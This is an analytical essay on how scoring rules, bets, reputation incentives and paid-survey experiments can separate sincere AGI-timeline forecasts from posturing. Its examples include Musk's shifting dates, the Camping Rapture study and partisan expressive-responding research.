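A forecaster who raises the forecast from 30% to 50% earns 0.17 points if the market closes at 60% and loses 0.08 if it closes at 30%. The last forecaster has seen everyone's contribution, so in theory the final forecast is a good substitute for the truth. If everybody repeats the same number, nobody improves on anyone else and the payments are zero, so agreeing without adding information is less attractive than it is under simple peer prediction.

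The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, are indifferent to risk, start from the same beliefs and have independent evidence. AGI forecasters read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks, so their evidence is probably not independent. Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree after hearing each other's evidence, which suggests that they started from different beliefs. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested payment schemes like this and that the results have been mixed.

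*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. Researchers settled the market at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75% of replication outcomes correctly, but the traders had believed that real outcomes would decide their payments. If they had known otherwise, they would have been trading an asset worth only what other traders thought it was worth, as in a bubble.

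### When a community shares a public line

These schemes can expose someone who postures alone. Suppose a sponsor pays each researcher at an AI company $100, minus $100 times the squared difference between her answer and her colleagues' median. If her colleagues honestly say that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and she says 60%, she receives $84 instead of $100.

Now suppose that all the researchers privately believe 20% but the company's public forecast is 60%, and each expects the others to repeat it. A researcher who repeats it loses nothing, while one who answers honestly loses $16, the same amount that exaggerating cost before. The researchers don't need to conspire, because a well-known public forecast is the obvious guess about what everyone else will say.

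Comparing the researchers with outsiders instead wouldn't make them report their beliefs either. If the researchers expect a panel of sceptics to have a median of 5%, their best answer is 5%, which isn't what they believe. Hiding their names would remove some of the pressure from employers and investors, but each researcher would still earn most by guessing what the others will say.

Critics of AGI timelines usually suspect this collective kind of posturing. They claim that companies or whole online communities reward early dates, and they seldom accuse a lone forecaster of exaggerating among honest colleagues. Payments based on other people's answers are therefore least reliable in the groups that critics suspect most.

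### Questions with earlier answers

A sponsor can score forecasts of near-term events that should be more likely if AGI is close, instead of relying on other people's answers. One forecaster can answer dozens of such questions.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance. She says that a certain milestone has a 90% chance of occurring by the end of 2027 if AGI is coming by 2030 and a 30% chance if it is not. She should then give the milestone a 66% chance overall (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). If she gives it only 40% when money depends on the answer, her chance of AGI by 2030 should be

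(0.40 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or about 17%.

The gap between 60% and 17% could mean that she was posturing or that she was careless with one of the conditional figures. A calculating person could close the gap by giving the milestone a 50% chance with AGI and 25% without it, which makes 40% consistent with her public forecast. The sponsor should therefore ask for the conditional figures well before revealing which questions will involve money.

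The sponsor can also check how she revises her forecast. On her original figures, the chance of AGI by 2030 should rise from 60% to 82% if the milestone occurs and fall to 18% if it does not. If she still says 60% after the milestone is missed, she needs to explain what else has changed.

Near-term accuracy may not settle disagreements about the longer term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. The scores could not show which side was right about extinction or whether either had misreported its beliefs.

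The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks for forecasts every month. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Many of its questions will have answers long before the dates given in most AGI forecasts. The fourth survey covered company valuations, hiring and data centres, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution a year later.

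Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth survey, which asked about both AGI timelines and progress on METR's measure of software tasks. An observer can therefore compare a panellist's date for AGI with their forecast of METR's measure, which can soon be checked. The comparison is most useful if the accuracy of the near-term forecast affects the panellist's pay or reputation.

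A LEAP question also shows how easily forecasts of other people's answers can be misread. It asked panellists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of what had happened. The institute wanted a question it could score, but it initially presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. A panellist who was certain that progress would fall on the border between moderate and rapid might expect the panel to split evenly between the two. Her 50% for "rapid" would then be a forecast of the panel's vote, not the probability she gave to rapid progress.

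titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many respondents had probably misread the question, which was long and complicated. The institute corrected its description but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions that could be scored, so that readers could tell what panellists believed about AI from what they believed about the panel.

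## When a forecaster also gains from an audience

Predicting an early date for AGI can bring money to a founder who needs investors or a pundit who needs subscribers. The money comes when the forecast is published and depends on what it says, not on whether it comes true. Bets and proper scoring rules favour honesty only among people without such income. Anyone who uses a stake to test a public figure's sincerity therefore has to compare the stake with what that person earns from the audience.

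### The condition for separation

On each $35 contract about an intelligence explosion, a sincere forecaster with a credence of 50% expects to gain $15, and a posturer who says 50% but believes 20% expects to lose $15. Suppose that accepting the bet makes the forecast more convincing, which is worth B dollars to either of them. If they have to buy N contracts, the posturer refuses only if

15N > B,

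and the sincere forecaster accepts only if

15N + B > what the risk and the trouble cost her.

The bet separates the sincere forecaster from the posturer when both conditions hold. If B is $3,000, the posturer refuses any bet on more than 200 contracts, a stake of $7,000. A sincere forecaster with savings of $100,000 can afford that stake. But the posturer would accept a bet on ten contracts, and several of the public bets on AI progress had stakes of $1,000 or less.

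With larger rewards, the risk starts to matter. Suppose the audience pays $50,000, both people have savings of $100,000, and a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The posturer then refuses any stake above about $73,000, while the sincere forecaster accepts anything up to about $124,000, so a stake between those figures separates them. Some stake will separate them whatever the reward, as long as they are equally rich and gain equally from the audience, because the sincere forecaster always thinks she is likelier to win. In practice, few people would ask a blogger to risk most of her savings.

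The range can disappear if the posturer gains more than the sincere forecaster. A rich posturer who earned $100,000 from the claim, and could ignore the risk, would accept any stake up to about $233,000. The sincere forecaster would refuse at $124,000, so raising the stake would drive her out first and leave only the posturer.

### How far an audience bends a probability

A scoring rule lets the forecaster choose her number, so the audience's reward distorts the number instead of deciding a yes or no. Suppose a sponsor pays S dollars minus S times the quadratic penalty, and the audience pays b dollars for each unit of stated probability. Moving from 0% to 100% would thus earn b. A forecaster with credence p who reports q loses S(q − p)² on average by misreporting and gains bq from the audience. The sum is greatest when the last bit of exaggeration costs as much as it earns:

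2S(q − p) = b, so q = p + b/(2S).

If S is $100 and b is $40, her best report is 20 points above her credence. With a credence of 20%, she reports 40%. The extra 20 points earn her $8 from the audience and cost her $4 in expected score. The formula applies until q reaches 100%, the highest probability she can report.

S must be at least ten times b to keep the exaggeration below five points, and fifty times b to keep it below one point. The rewards in this table are invented.

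| Speaker | Reward for ten more points of stated probability | b | S that limits exaggeration to 5 points | S that limits it to 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pundit | $500 in subscriptions | $5,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Advocate | $20,000 in donations to the cause | $200,000 | $2 million | $10 million |
| Founder raising money | $1 million on the value of the founder's shares | $10 million | $100 million | $500 million |

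A $100 prize would be too small to deter any of the three from saying 100%. Under the $100 million scheme, a founder who honestly reported a credence of 20% would collect $84 million on average, and no sponsor will pay that for a forecast. The sponsor could charge the founder the penalty instead, but she would decline to take part and make the same claim in an interview, where she would face no penalty.

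Readers seldom know b, but those who know both b and S can recover a forecaster's credence by subtracting b/(2S) from her forecast. This correction doesn't make forecasters honest. If readers take 20 points off every forecast, a forecaster who believes 20% and says so seems to believe 0%, so she has to exaggerate to be understood.

A sponsor who does know the size of the forecaster's outside gain can cancel it. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) studies experts who care about the decision that their forecast will influence. He proposes a compensation rule, a payment that offsets this interest so that the expert's total reward works like an ordinary scoring rule. In the $40 example, the sponsor would charge the forecaster 40 cents for every point of probability she states. For a founder, the charge would be $100,000 a point, and the sponsor would have to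 estimate how investors react to her statements.

### Stakes in the event itself

A forecaster may also own something whose value depends on whether AGI arrives, such as shares in an AI company. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed such outside stakes in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999). They compared payment by lottery, scoring rules, and promissory notes that pay a fixed sum if the event happens.

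If every dollar is worth the same to the forecaster, the lottery, scoring rules and promissory notes all recover her credence, however large her outside stake. If a dollar is worth less to her when she is richer, an outside stake can lead her to misreport under all three. Without an outside stake, the lottery still recovers her credence, but scoring rules and promissory notes give a wrong figure, though the error vanishes as the payments shrink.

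For example, AGI might make a founder ten times richer, so that a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her. If she thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, her best report under a scoring rule with small payments is about 9%. Her shares give her a reason to report a lower probability, while investors in the audience give her a reason to report a higher one. If she reports 50%, the two distortions may have happened to cancel out.

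Small payments reduce the errors that come from valuing dollars unequally, but they increase b/(2S). A sponsor testing a wealthy person who has a following can't choose a payment size that solves both problems.

### Bets that people make to be seen

A public bet attracts attention that a private one would not. Discussing his €10,000 bet with Vasco Grilo, Greg Colbourn said his major motive was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is". He thought a smaller sum would have had less impact. He would also have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger from AI, because a bet against someone basically on his side sent a weaker signal.

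Someone who gave doom by the deadline only a 10% chance would have expected to repay €18,000, roughly €6,000 more than Grilo's money would have grown to at 5% a year. An advocate with that belief could still have accepted the bet if he valued the publicity at more than €6,000. Colbourn's acceptance is still good evidence that he wanted people to take the danger seriously, and it would be odd to pay for that if he thought the danger was imaginary.

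One critic in the discussion thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a statement of belief when the bettor expects to lose money and make up for it in publicity. Another agreed that such signalling makes bets a worse guide to what people think. Colbourn denied that he expected a loss, but his defence relied partly on his credence in doom, which the bet was supposed to demonstrate.

The critic's more extreme example was the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan. In March 2023 he bet $1 million against one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, that the price of bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. He conceded in early May and said he had spent the money to warn people about the US economy. No belief about bitcoin could justify those terms, because he could have bought about 38 bitcoins with the $1 million. They would have been worth $38 million if he was right, and he would still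 have owned them if he was wrong. Winning the bet would have earned him only one bitcoin. His willingness to lose $1 million is evidence of how much he valued the warning, but it reveals almost nothing about how likely he thought his forecast was.

In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan disputes the view, which he attributes to Tyler Cowen and Noah Smith, that bets reveal "personality traits and public posturing". Srinivasan's bet fits that view well, but Caplan can answer that most bettors have no large audience and choose sensible odds.

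Robin Hanson accepts that people bet to persuade, and thinks they should. He sees a bet as a kind of argument. People who argue already spend time and effort trying to change others' minds, and he considers betting a reasonable way to do it because, other things being equal, someone who believes a claim more strongly will stake more on it. One of his readers replied that bets will stop being persuasive once everybody knows people use them as arguments, because anyone who wants influence will make them. Another said that the bettor is simply buying persuasiveness.

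Hanson is right that belief makes people more willing to bet, other things being equal, but they aren't equal when bettors have different audiences. Suppose a contract that pays $100 if the forecast comes true sells for $35. A buyer with a credence of 50% and no audience expects to gain $15 on each contract. A buyer with a credence of 20% expects the same gain if his audience pays him $30 for each contract he buys. An observer who sees both buy can't tell which one has the higher credence without knowing about the $30.

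Publicity changes how much observers should learn from a forecaster's accepting or refusing a bet. Suppose, as before, that 30% of sincere speakers and 10% of posturers would accept an obscure bet, so that acceptance triples the odds of sincerity. If a famous bet attracted 60% of sincere speakers and 40% of posturers, acceptance would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Refusal would be slightly stronger evidence against sincerity, multiplying the odds by 0.67 instead of 0.78.

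Challengers gain from publicity too. Wadhwa and Marcus report that Marcus's newsletter had close to 10,000 views within a couple of hours of the first offer to Musk in 2022. The writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet online beside the one between Kurzweil and Kapor, and a large AI conference offered to host a debate. An offer that nobody is likely to accept costs very little. If a challenger secretly thought that Musk had a 60% chance of being right, a $100,000 bet at even odds would lose the challenger $20,000 on average. With a 1% chance that Musk would accept, the average cost of making the offer would be $200. Nothing suggests that Marcus doubted his own position, but his offers are no better as evidence that he was sincere than Musk's silence is as evidence that Musk was not.

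Audiences also tend to remember which side someone took and forget the odds. Remmelt, who campaigns against AI companies, made another public offer to bet on a crash. He would receive $25,000 if a crash happened and pay $3,125 if it didn't, so he would break even if the chance of a crash were 11%. When he discussed such a bet online, a reader remarked that it was not really a bearish signal.

### Reputation and the pull of the consensus

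Many forecasters have nothing to sell except their reputation for forecasting well. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that this doesn't guarantee honesty. In the paper's model, everyone starts with the same expectation, each forecaster receives some private evidence, and an honest forecast is a weighted average of the two.

Suppose everyone expects AGI in 2040, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and the two deserve equal weight, so her honest forecast is 2035. If her audience assumes her forecast is honest, it will work out what her evidence was and later judge her by how close that evidence came to the truth. She thinks AGI will most likely arrive around 2035, so she wants the audience to believe her evidence pointed to 2035 rather than 2030. She therefore forecasts 2037 or 2038, as an honest forecaster with evidence for 2035 would.

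An audience that understands her incentive to seem well informed will no longer take her forecast at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that in equilibrium her forecasts are then no longer biased towards the consensus, but they are less precise than honest ones.

A contest that rewards only the closest forecast has the opposite effect. If AGI arrives near 2040, the winner will share the credit with the many others who predicted it, but if it arrives in 2030, few people will share the credit. In the model's equilibrium with very many contestants, the forecaster gives her private evidence a weight of 62% instead of the honest 50%, and forecasts 2034. The prize need not be cash. The Wall Street Journal has rewarded the most accurate economist in its survey with an article, and the public remembers who came first more easily than the size of anyone's error.

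Concern for reputation can also lead forecasters to exaggerate when they know how good they are. Well-informed people depart from the consensus more often, so a bold forecast can suggest talent. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) describes how experts with a reputation to protect may stay close to the likely consensus, while those with one to build may overstate outcomes they expect others to understate. An established professor and a new blogger who privately agree about when AGI will arrive could therefore publish very different timelines.

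The evidence from economics mostly points to exaggeration. The error in an honest forecast should not be predictable from the forecast itself. If unusually high forecasts turn out too high on average, and unusually low ones too low, the forecasters have put too much weight on their own evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies find this pattern, and that the better-controlled ones find it clearly in stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings. Other economists doubt the statistical significance of some of these results, because a single surprise can make everybody wrong in the same direction. Sincere overconfidence could also produce this pattern.

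In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputational theory in a laboratory experiment where evaluators compared each report with the actual outcome. As the theory predicts, people reported truthfully more often when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected them to be truthful. AGI's arrival date is uncertain, but many evaluators of AGI forecasts already expect to be misled.

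Anonymity should remove the reward a forecaster gets from an audience, and some economic surveys have hidden their participants' names since 1946 for this reason. However, Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an analysis of one such survey which found that its forecasters faced much the same incentives as named ones. Anonymous forecasters may still want to be consistent with what they have said elsewhere.

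Ottaviani and Sørensen deliberately leave out "partisan" forecasters, such as founders, who profit from what investors do with the forecast. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) later combined reputation, competition and bias in one model and showed how to estimate it from data. Contests push forecasters away from the consensus in both directions, so sceptics exaggerate too, while a founder's interest in the share price pushes only towards early dates. A statistician could look for either pattern in hundreds of short-term AI forecasts, but not in forecasts of AGI's arrival, which is a single event.

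### Contests that only one person can win

The same pressure affects forecasters who state probabilities. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models a forecaster who cares partly about her score under a proper scoring rule and partly about beating a rival. She typically does best by exaggerating her probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

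*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters compete for one prize, which goes to the better score. One believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so by her own estimate lying raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%.

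Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results on the data-science site Kaggle. He explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

In very large contests, forecasters may stop reporting honest probabilities. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) proves that with enough identical contestants, every symmetric equilibrium consists only of forecasts of 0% and 100%. If AGI by 2030 had a 20% chance and 1,000 pundits knew it, each would in effect pick an outcome at random, with about 200 forecasting 100% and 800 forecasting 0%. An observer could recover the 20% by counting the forecasts, but could learn almost nothing from any one of them. If AGI arrived by 2030, the public would celebrate a winner who had been lucky and knew no more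 than the others.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner without using chance cannot give every forecaster a strict incentive to be honest. Their solution is a lottery in which each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning the prize, and that chance rises or falls according to how her score compares with the average of the others' scores. In the example with two forecasters, under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast of 80% gives her a 50.5% chance of winning, while saying 95% gives her 49.4%. Honesty now improves her chance, but only slightly, and the better forecaster is not much more likely to win. With 100 contestants and a single question, nobody's chance can exceed 2%.

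A second version runs a separate lottery for each of many independent events and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The probability that it picks the best forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows. AGI forecasts lack the many independent events this requires. Journalists also don't use lotteries to decide who gets credit for predicting AGI, so forecasters who want that credit still have a reason to exaggerate.

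### Wealth and the charge against Elon Musk

Marcus wrote in September 2026 that Musk's projections miss "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction". Musk had ignored two offers from Marcus to bet a million dollars. In 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus had suggested a different motive, that optimism about AI might distract people from problems with Tesla's self-driving software. They conceded that $500,000 was "chump change" for Musk.

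The separation condition implies that such offers can reveal little about a forecaster's sincerity. A founder with shares worth $200 billion who is certain to lose a $10 million bet would still break even if accepting it raised the share price by 0.005%. For a $1 million bet, a rise of 0.0005% would be enough. To test this founder as severely as a $35,000 stake tests someone with savings of $100,000, the stake would have to be $70 billion. At the price of the $35 contract, a critic would have to put up $130 billion on the other side.

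The founder could avoid needing an opponent by promising to give away 1% of the shares, or $2 billion, if the date passed without AGI. The founder would gain only credibility in return. A sincere founder who saw a 60% chance of AGI by that date would expect to lose $800 million, and a posturer who saw a 20% chance would expect to lose $1.6 billion. The pledge would distinguish between them only if it raised the value of their shares by between 0.4% and 0.8%, and nobody could know that in advance.

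Musk's forecasts have changed. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk predicts AGI by 2026* noted that he had predicted 2025 a year earlier. *马斯克最新访谈*, 赵's Chinese account of Musk's interview with The Economist, reported that in July 2026 he expected AI to pass human intelligence in about five years. In August he posted a much earlier date, but for something else.

| When Musk spoke | What he predicted | By when |
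|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| Late 2025 | AGI | 2026 |
| July 2026 | AI passes human intelligence | About 2031 |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |

The last two rows do not necessarily contradict each other. In 2024 Musk distinguished AI smarter than any one person from AI smarter than all humans together, which he put about five years away. "Human intelligence" in July may have meant the latter. Marcus treats the 2024 and August 2026 forecasts as the same prediction with a later date. They are similar, but the newer one excludes physical work.

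Missed dates are poor evidence of posturing, even when they are all too early. A self-deceived enthusiast will also predict dates that are too early, and technology founders are probably more optimistic than most people. If 80% of self-deceived enthusiasts and 90% of posturers would have produced a record like Musk's, the record multiplies the odds of posturing by only about 1.1. Showing that Musk would benefit from a higher share price doesn't help either, because he would benefit whether or not he believed his dates. His latest date is also not unusual, since Daniel Kokotajlo, who doesn't run an AI company, expects the full automation of AI research about as soon.

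Some of what Musk says does not fit the charge well. In the July interview he said that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, and he did not reject a 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity. Someone who wanted only to please shareholders would probably have avoided both subjects, although frightening claims can also make a technology sound valuable.

The charge against Musk would be much stronger if a private message or internal plan from the same month gave a later date for the same event. Sworn testimony would also help, since lying under oath carries a heavier penalty than losing a bet. If his dates moved earlier before share sales and fundraising rounds, then later again afterwards without any news about AI, self-deception would be a less plausible explanation. A record of sober forecasts about technologies in which he had no financial stake would also make self-deception less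 plausible. Marcus's essay documents the slipping dates and names a motive, but it offers no evidence of this kind about what Musk privately believes.

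## Experiments on whether money changes stated beliefs

A forecaster's response to a payment is better evidence of belief if the response is private. In May 2011, four economists came close to arranging this privacy in an experiment with people who expected the world to end within two weeks. Political scientists have since paid thousands of ordinary Americans for accurate answers to partisan questions. Both kinds of experiment help estimate how much of what people profess they actually believe.

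### The followers of Harold Camping

Harold Camping, co-founder and president of the American Christian network Family Radio, announced that the Rapture would take place on May 21, 2011. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. Camping said that God would take the saved to heaven that day, everyone else would suffer five months of chaos, and the world would end on October 21. If he was right, money would be useless to everyone after May 21, so anyone who believed him had no reason to want money that arrived later.

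Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, used this to measure belief. They recruited followers outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on May 8 and 15. For comparison, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists outside a church in San Francisco on May 14. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day, but their church refuses to set a date. After excluding a mother and daughter who had discussed the experiment and two people who were only observing the group, the researchers had 23 followers and 29 Adventists.

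Each participant chose between $5 that day and larger sums in four weeks, after the predicted Rapture:

1. A sheet showed 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500. The participant circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 at once.
2. A researcher tossed one coin for some participants and four for others. The choice counted only if every coin came up heads, a chance of 50% or about 6%.
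3. If the choice counted, the researcher drew a ball. A participant who had circled that amount received a check for it, payable in four weeks. Anyone else received a $5 check to cash immediately.

This is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, published in 1964. The ball sets the payment, so participants can't raise it by demanding more. Someone who would accept $20 but circles only amounts above $100 loses the chance to be paid anything from $20 to $100.

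The median Adventist was willing to forgo $5 immediately for $7 later, and the average amount required was about $20. Of the 23 followers, 22 turned down every later payment below $500, and nearly all preferred $5 immediately even to $500 later. The remaining follower wanted at least $200 to wait.

We can convert these answers into credences if we assume that, apart from their belief in the Rapture, the followers were as patient as the median Adventist. A follower who gives the Rapture a probability c expects to be able to use the later payment with probability 1 − c, so the smallest later sum worth accepting rises from the median Adventist's $7 to $7 / (1 − c).

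| Credence in the Rapture | Smallest later sum worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0% | $7 |
| 10% | $8 |
| 50% | $14 |
| 90% | $70 |
| 98.6% | $500 |

Refusing everything below $500 therefore implies a credence of at least 98.6%. Even someone who was 90% sure should have circled every amount from $70 up. The method can't distinguish 98.6% from complete certainty, because university research ethics rules kept the researchers from offering more than $500.

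A follower who only pretended to believe had a good reason to circle the larger sums. When the draw counted, someone willing to wait for anything above $5 could expect $79. Refusing every later sum therefore cost a pretender about $37 on average in the group with a 50% chance that the draw would count, and less than $5 in the group with a 6% chance. Augenblick and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, as one would expect if nobody was pretending, but with only 23 followers they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

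The researchers had varied the chance of payment to test a theory about where such beliefs come from. In their model, based on Pascal's wager, people can choose what to believe, and God rewards only complete faith. People who already think the Rapture fairly likely choose to become certain of it, and everyone else keeps their original opinion. Making the belief more expensive should deter people who would only just have chosen certainty. The experiment found no sign of this, perhaps because few such people were at the Bible study two weeks before the predicted date.

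A person who chose to believe something for a reward would still be sincere, since their stated probability would match the one they acted on. An AI founder whose career benefits from believing AGI will arrive early could form that belief in the same way, and would then pass a perfectly designed test of sincerity.

The followers were extremely confident, and they were wrong. So even if a critic finds a forecaster's AGI timeline absurd, that doesn't show that the forecaster is posturing.

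Setting a new date after a missed one doesn't indicate insincerity either. Augenblick and colleagues read 1,538 posts on the followers' online forum from the months before and after May 21. Two hours after the Rapture was due to begin, the moderator suggested that Camping had misread the time and that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. After midnight passed, someone pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving time. The revisions continued until about May 23, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had occurred. People who had just given up money for the first date were probably sincere about the later ones too.

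The experiment has weaknesses besides its small sample. About half of the people approached declined after reading the consent form. Some told the researchers that the task resembled gambling, or work on the Sabbath, which suggests that the strictest members stayed out. Doubters may have stayed out too, so the result applies to the committed followers who took part, not to all Family Radio listeners. Followers might also have refused later payments because they did not trust strangers to send them, though the Adventists' willingness to wait for $7 makes that less likely.

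### Private choices and public ones

Participants made their choices privately. The researchers collected no names, promised not to publish anyone's answers, and tried to stop people from talking to each other. A follower who professed belief only to please fellow members could have circled the larger sums without the others knowing.

Suppose instead that the whole Bible study had watched, and that a pretender valued his standing there at $100. Refusing the later money would have cost him about $37 on average in the 50% group, which is less than $100, so he would have refused it. Sincere followers would have refused too, so an observer could not have told them apart from the pretender. In private, the pretender would have taken the money. Privacy therefore made a payment of a few dozen dollars a better test of sincerity than many public bets of several thousand.

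Greg Colbourn made his prepaid bets partly for the publicity. Comparing the terms someone accepts in private with the terms they accept in public gives an estimate of how much they value publicity, but public bets alone don't allow that comparison.

Complete privacy is hard to achieve. In the Rapture experiment, a researcher helped some participants who did not understand the procedure at first, and every participant took the completed sheet to a researcher. Someone who had just professed certainty might therefore have refused the money to avoid looking inconsistent. A believer with some doubts might also have thought that God was watching and would count circling $500 as a failure of faith. Augenblick and colleagues' model ties salvation to belief, not to the amount circled, but a nervous follower might not have relied on that distinction.

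Survey researchers sometimes use a list experiment to measure agreement with a sensitive statement without learning any individual's answer. They show one group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus the sensitive one, and ask each person only how many they agree with. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement.

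In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) used a list experiment, which hides individual answers, to study the claim that Joe Biden won the 2020 US election only because of fraud. Among Republicans, 55.0% agreed when asked directly, compared with an estimated 52.7% in the list experiment. The difference was well within the margin of error. However, an online survey has hardly any audience, so hiding the answers could not have changed much. The result is therefore a poor guide to people who make their claims in front of investors or employees.

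List experiments also need large samples. With about 1,600 Republicans, the standard error was 4.4 percentage points. If an AI company used one to ask 300 employees whether they privately believed its public date for AGI, the standard error would be around 10 points, so the true share could be 20 points above or below the estimate.

### Paying for answers to partisan questions

Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% to 5.5% between 1980 and 1988, when Ronald Reagan was president. In a 1988 survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans said that it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may have believed what they said, or they may have used the question to express their opinion of Reagan. Political scientists call the second possibility expressive responding, a form of posturing in which the only audience may be the interviewer or the respondents themselves.

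Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether money changes stated beliefs using national samples of 618 Americans in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person answered five factual questions on subjects such as unemployment, the federal debt and health insurance. In each survey, a randomly chosen group earned money for each correct answer, $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008, another group received no money but read a message in red asking them to answer as accurately as they could. Time limits made it harder to look up the answers.

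The researchers measured bias as the percentage of errors that made a respondent's own party look good minus the percentage that made it look bad.

| Survey | Bias, no incentive | Bias, request for accuracy | Bias, payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 12.9 points | Not tested | 8.1 points |
| 2008 | 9.9 points | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Both | 11.5 points | Not tested | 6.1 points |

Payment removed almost half of the bias across the two surveys, with a wide margin of error. An unpaid request to be accurate worked about as well. This suggests that many biased answers were careless rather than dishonest, because a request would not deter somebody determined to mislead. Prior and colleagues give a similar explanation. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may assume it is high because a Republican is president. The same person may search their memory for a better answer when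 asked to be accurate.

Half of the 2008 respondents saw questions that mentioned President Bush by name. Bias was somewhat higher in this group, and the incentives worked only about half as well, though both differences could be due to chance. If AGI forecasters behave similarly, asking when OpenAI will build AGI might produce more partisan answers than asking when anyone will.

John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber published a similar pair of experiments in the same year. As Prior and colleagues describe them, the first was part of a large survey of American voters in 2008, and the second used workers recruited online in 2012. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. The second experiment also paid some people for admitting that they did not know, which shrank the gap further. Many people had apparently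 been giving their party's answer because they did not know the correct one.

An AGI forecaster may be in the same position. Interviewers ask for a year and seldom reward "I don't know", so a guest with no settled view may repeat the date colleagues usually give. Paying that guest for accuracy, or for admitting ignorance, might change the answer, but the change wouldn't show that the first answer was a lie.

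Bryan Caplan, who has made several of the public bets on AI, welcomed Bullock and his colleagues' results in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. He has long argued that people are irrational about politics largely because they have little incentive to be right. The estimated effects were larger than even he had expected. He thinks payment may improve people's thinking as well as their honesty. The two effects are hard to separate because an experimenter sees only that the answer has changed.

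Later studies have found smaller effects. PoliSciData summarises a reanalysis of 44 American studies, covering 242 questions, in which treatments designed to reduce expressive responding shrank partisan bias by about 25% on average. Payments for correct answers did better than most other methods, removing about a third. Insincerity therefore accounted for only part of the disagreement between the parties. Even without treatment, Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about which claims were more likely to be true. Their average answers had a correlation of 0.81 across the questions, which rose to 0.86 with treatment.

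The evidence is less clear on whether well-informed people exaggerate more. Prior and colleagues found that bias in unpaid answers rose with political knowledge, and that incentives removed this pattern. But the reanalysis found no clear sign that the treatments had more effect on educated people or strong partisans. These studies therefore give little reason to assume that AI experts exaggerate more or less than the public.

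### Paying for predictions

Paying people for correct answers is awkward when they disagree about who decides what is correct. A respondent who distrusts the researcher may give the answer they expect to be paid for. Graham and Yair avoided this by asking about events whose outcomes would soon be beyond dispute.

In late November 2020, when Donald Trump was trying to overturn his election defeat, researchers asked about 930 Republicans who would be president on January 21, 2021. Each person then chose between a ticket for a $100 draw that could win only if Biden was president on that date and one that could win only if Trump was. In July 2021, the researchers studied belief in a rumour that Trump would return to office by the end of August. This time, they randomly assigned respondents either to just answer the question or to choose a ticket for a $500 draw.

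| Prediction | Republicans who made it without payment | Republicans who chose the matching ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Trump will be president on January 21, 2021 | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| Trump will return to office by the end of August 2021 | 14.9% | 14.5% |

So about a fifth of the Republicans who made the first prediction seem not to have believed it. The difference on the second prediction was too small to distinguish from chance. Graham and Yair conclude that at least 90% of those who predicted Trump's return were sincere.

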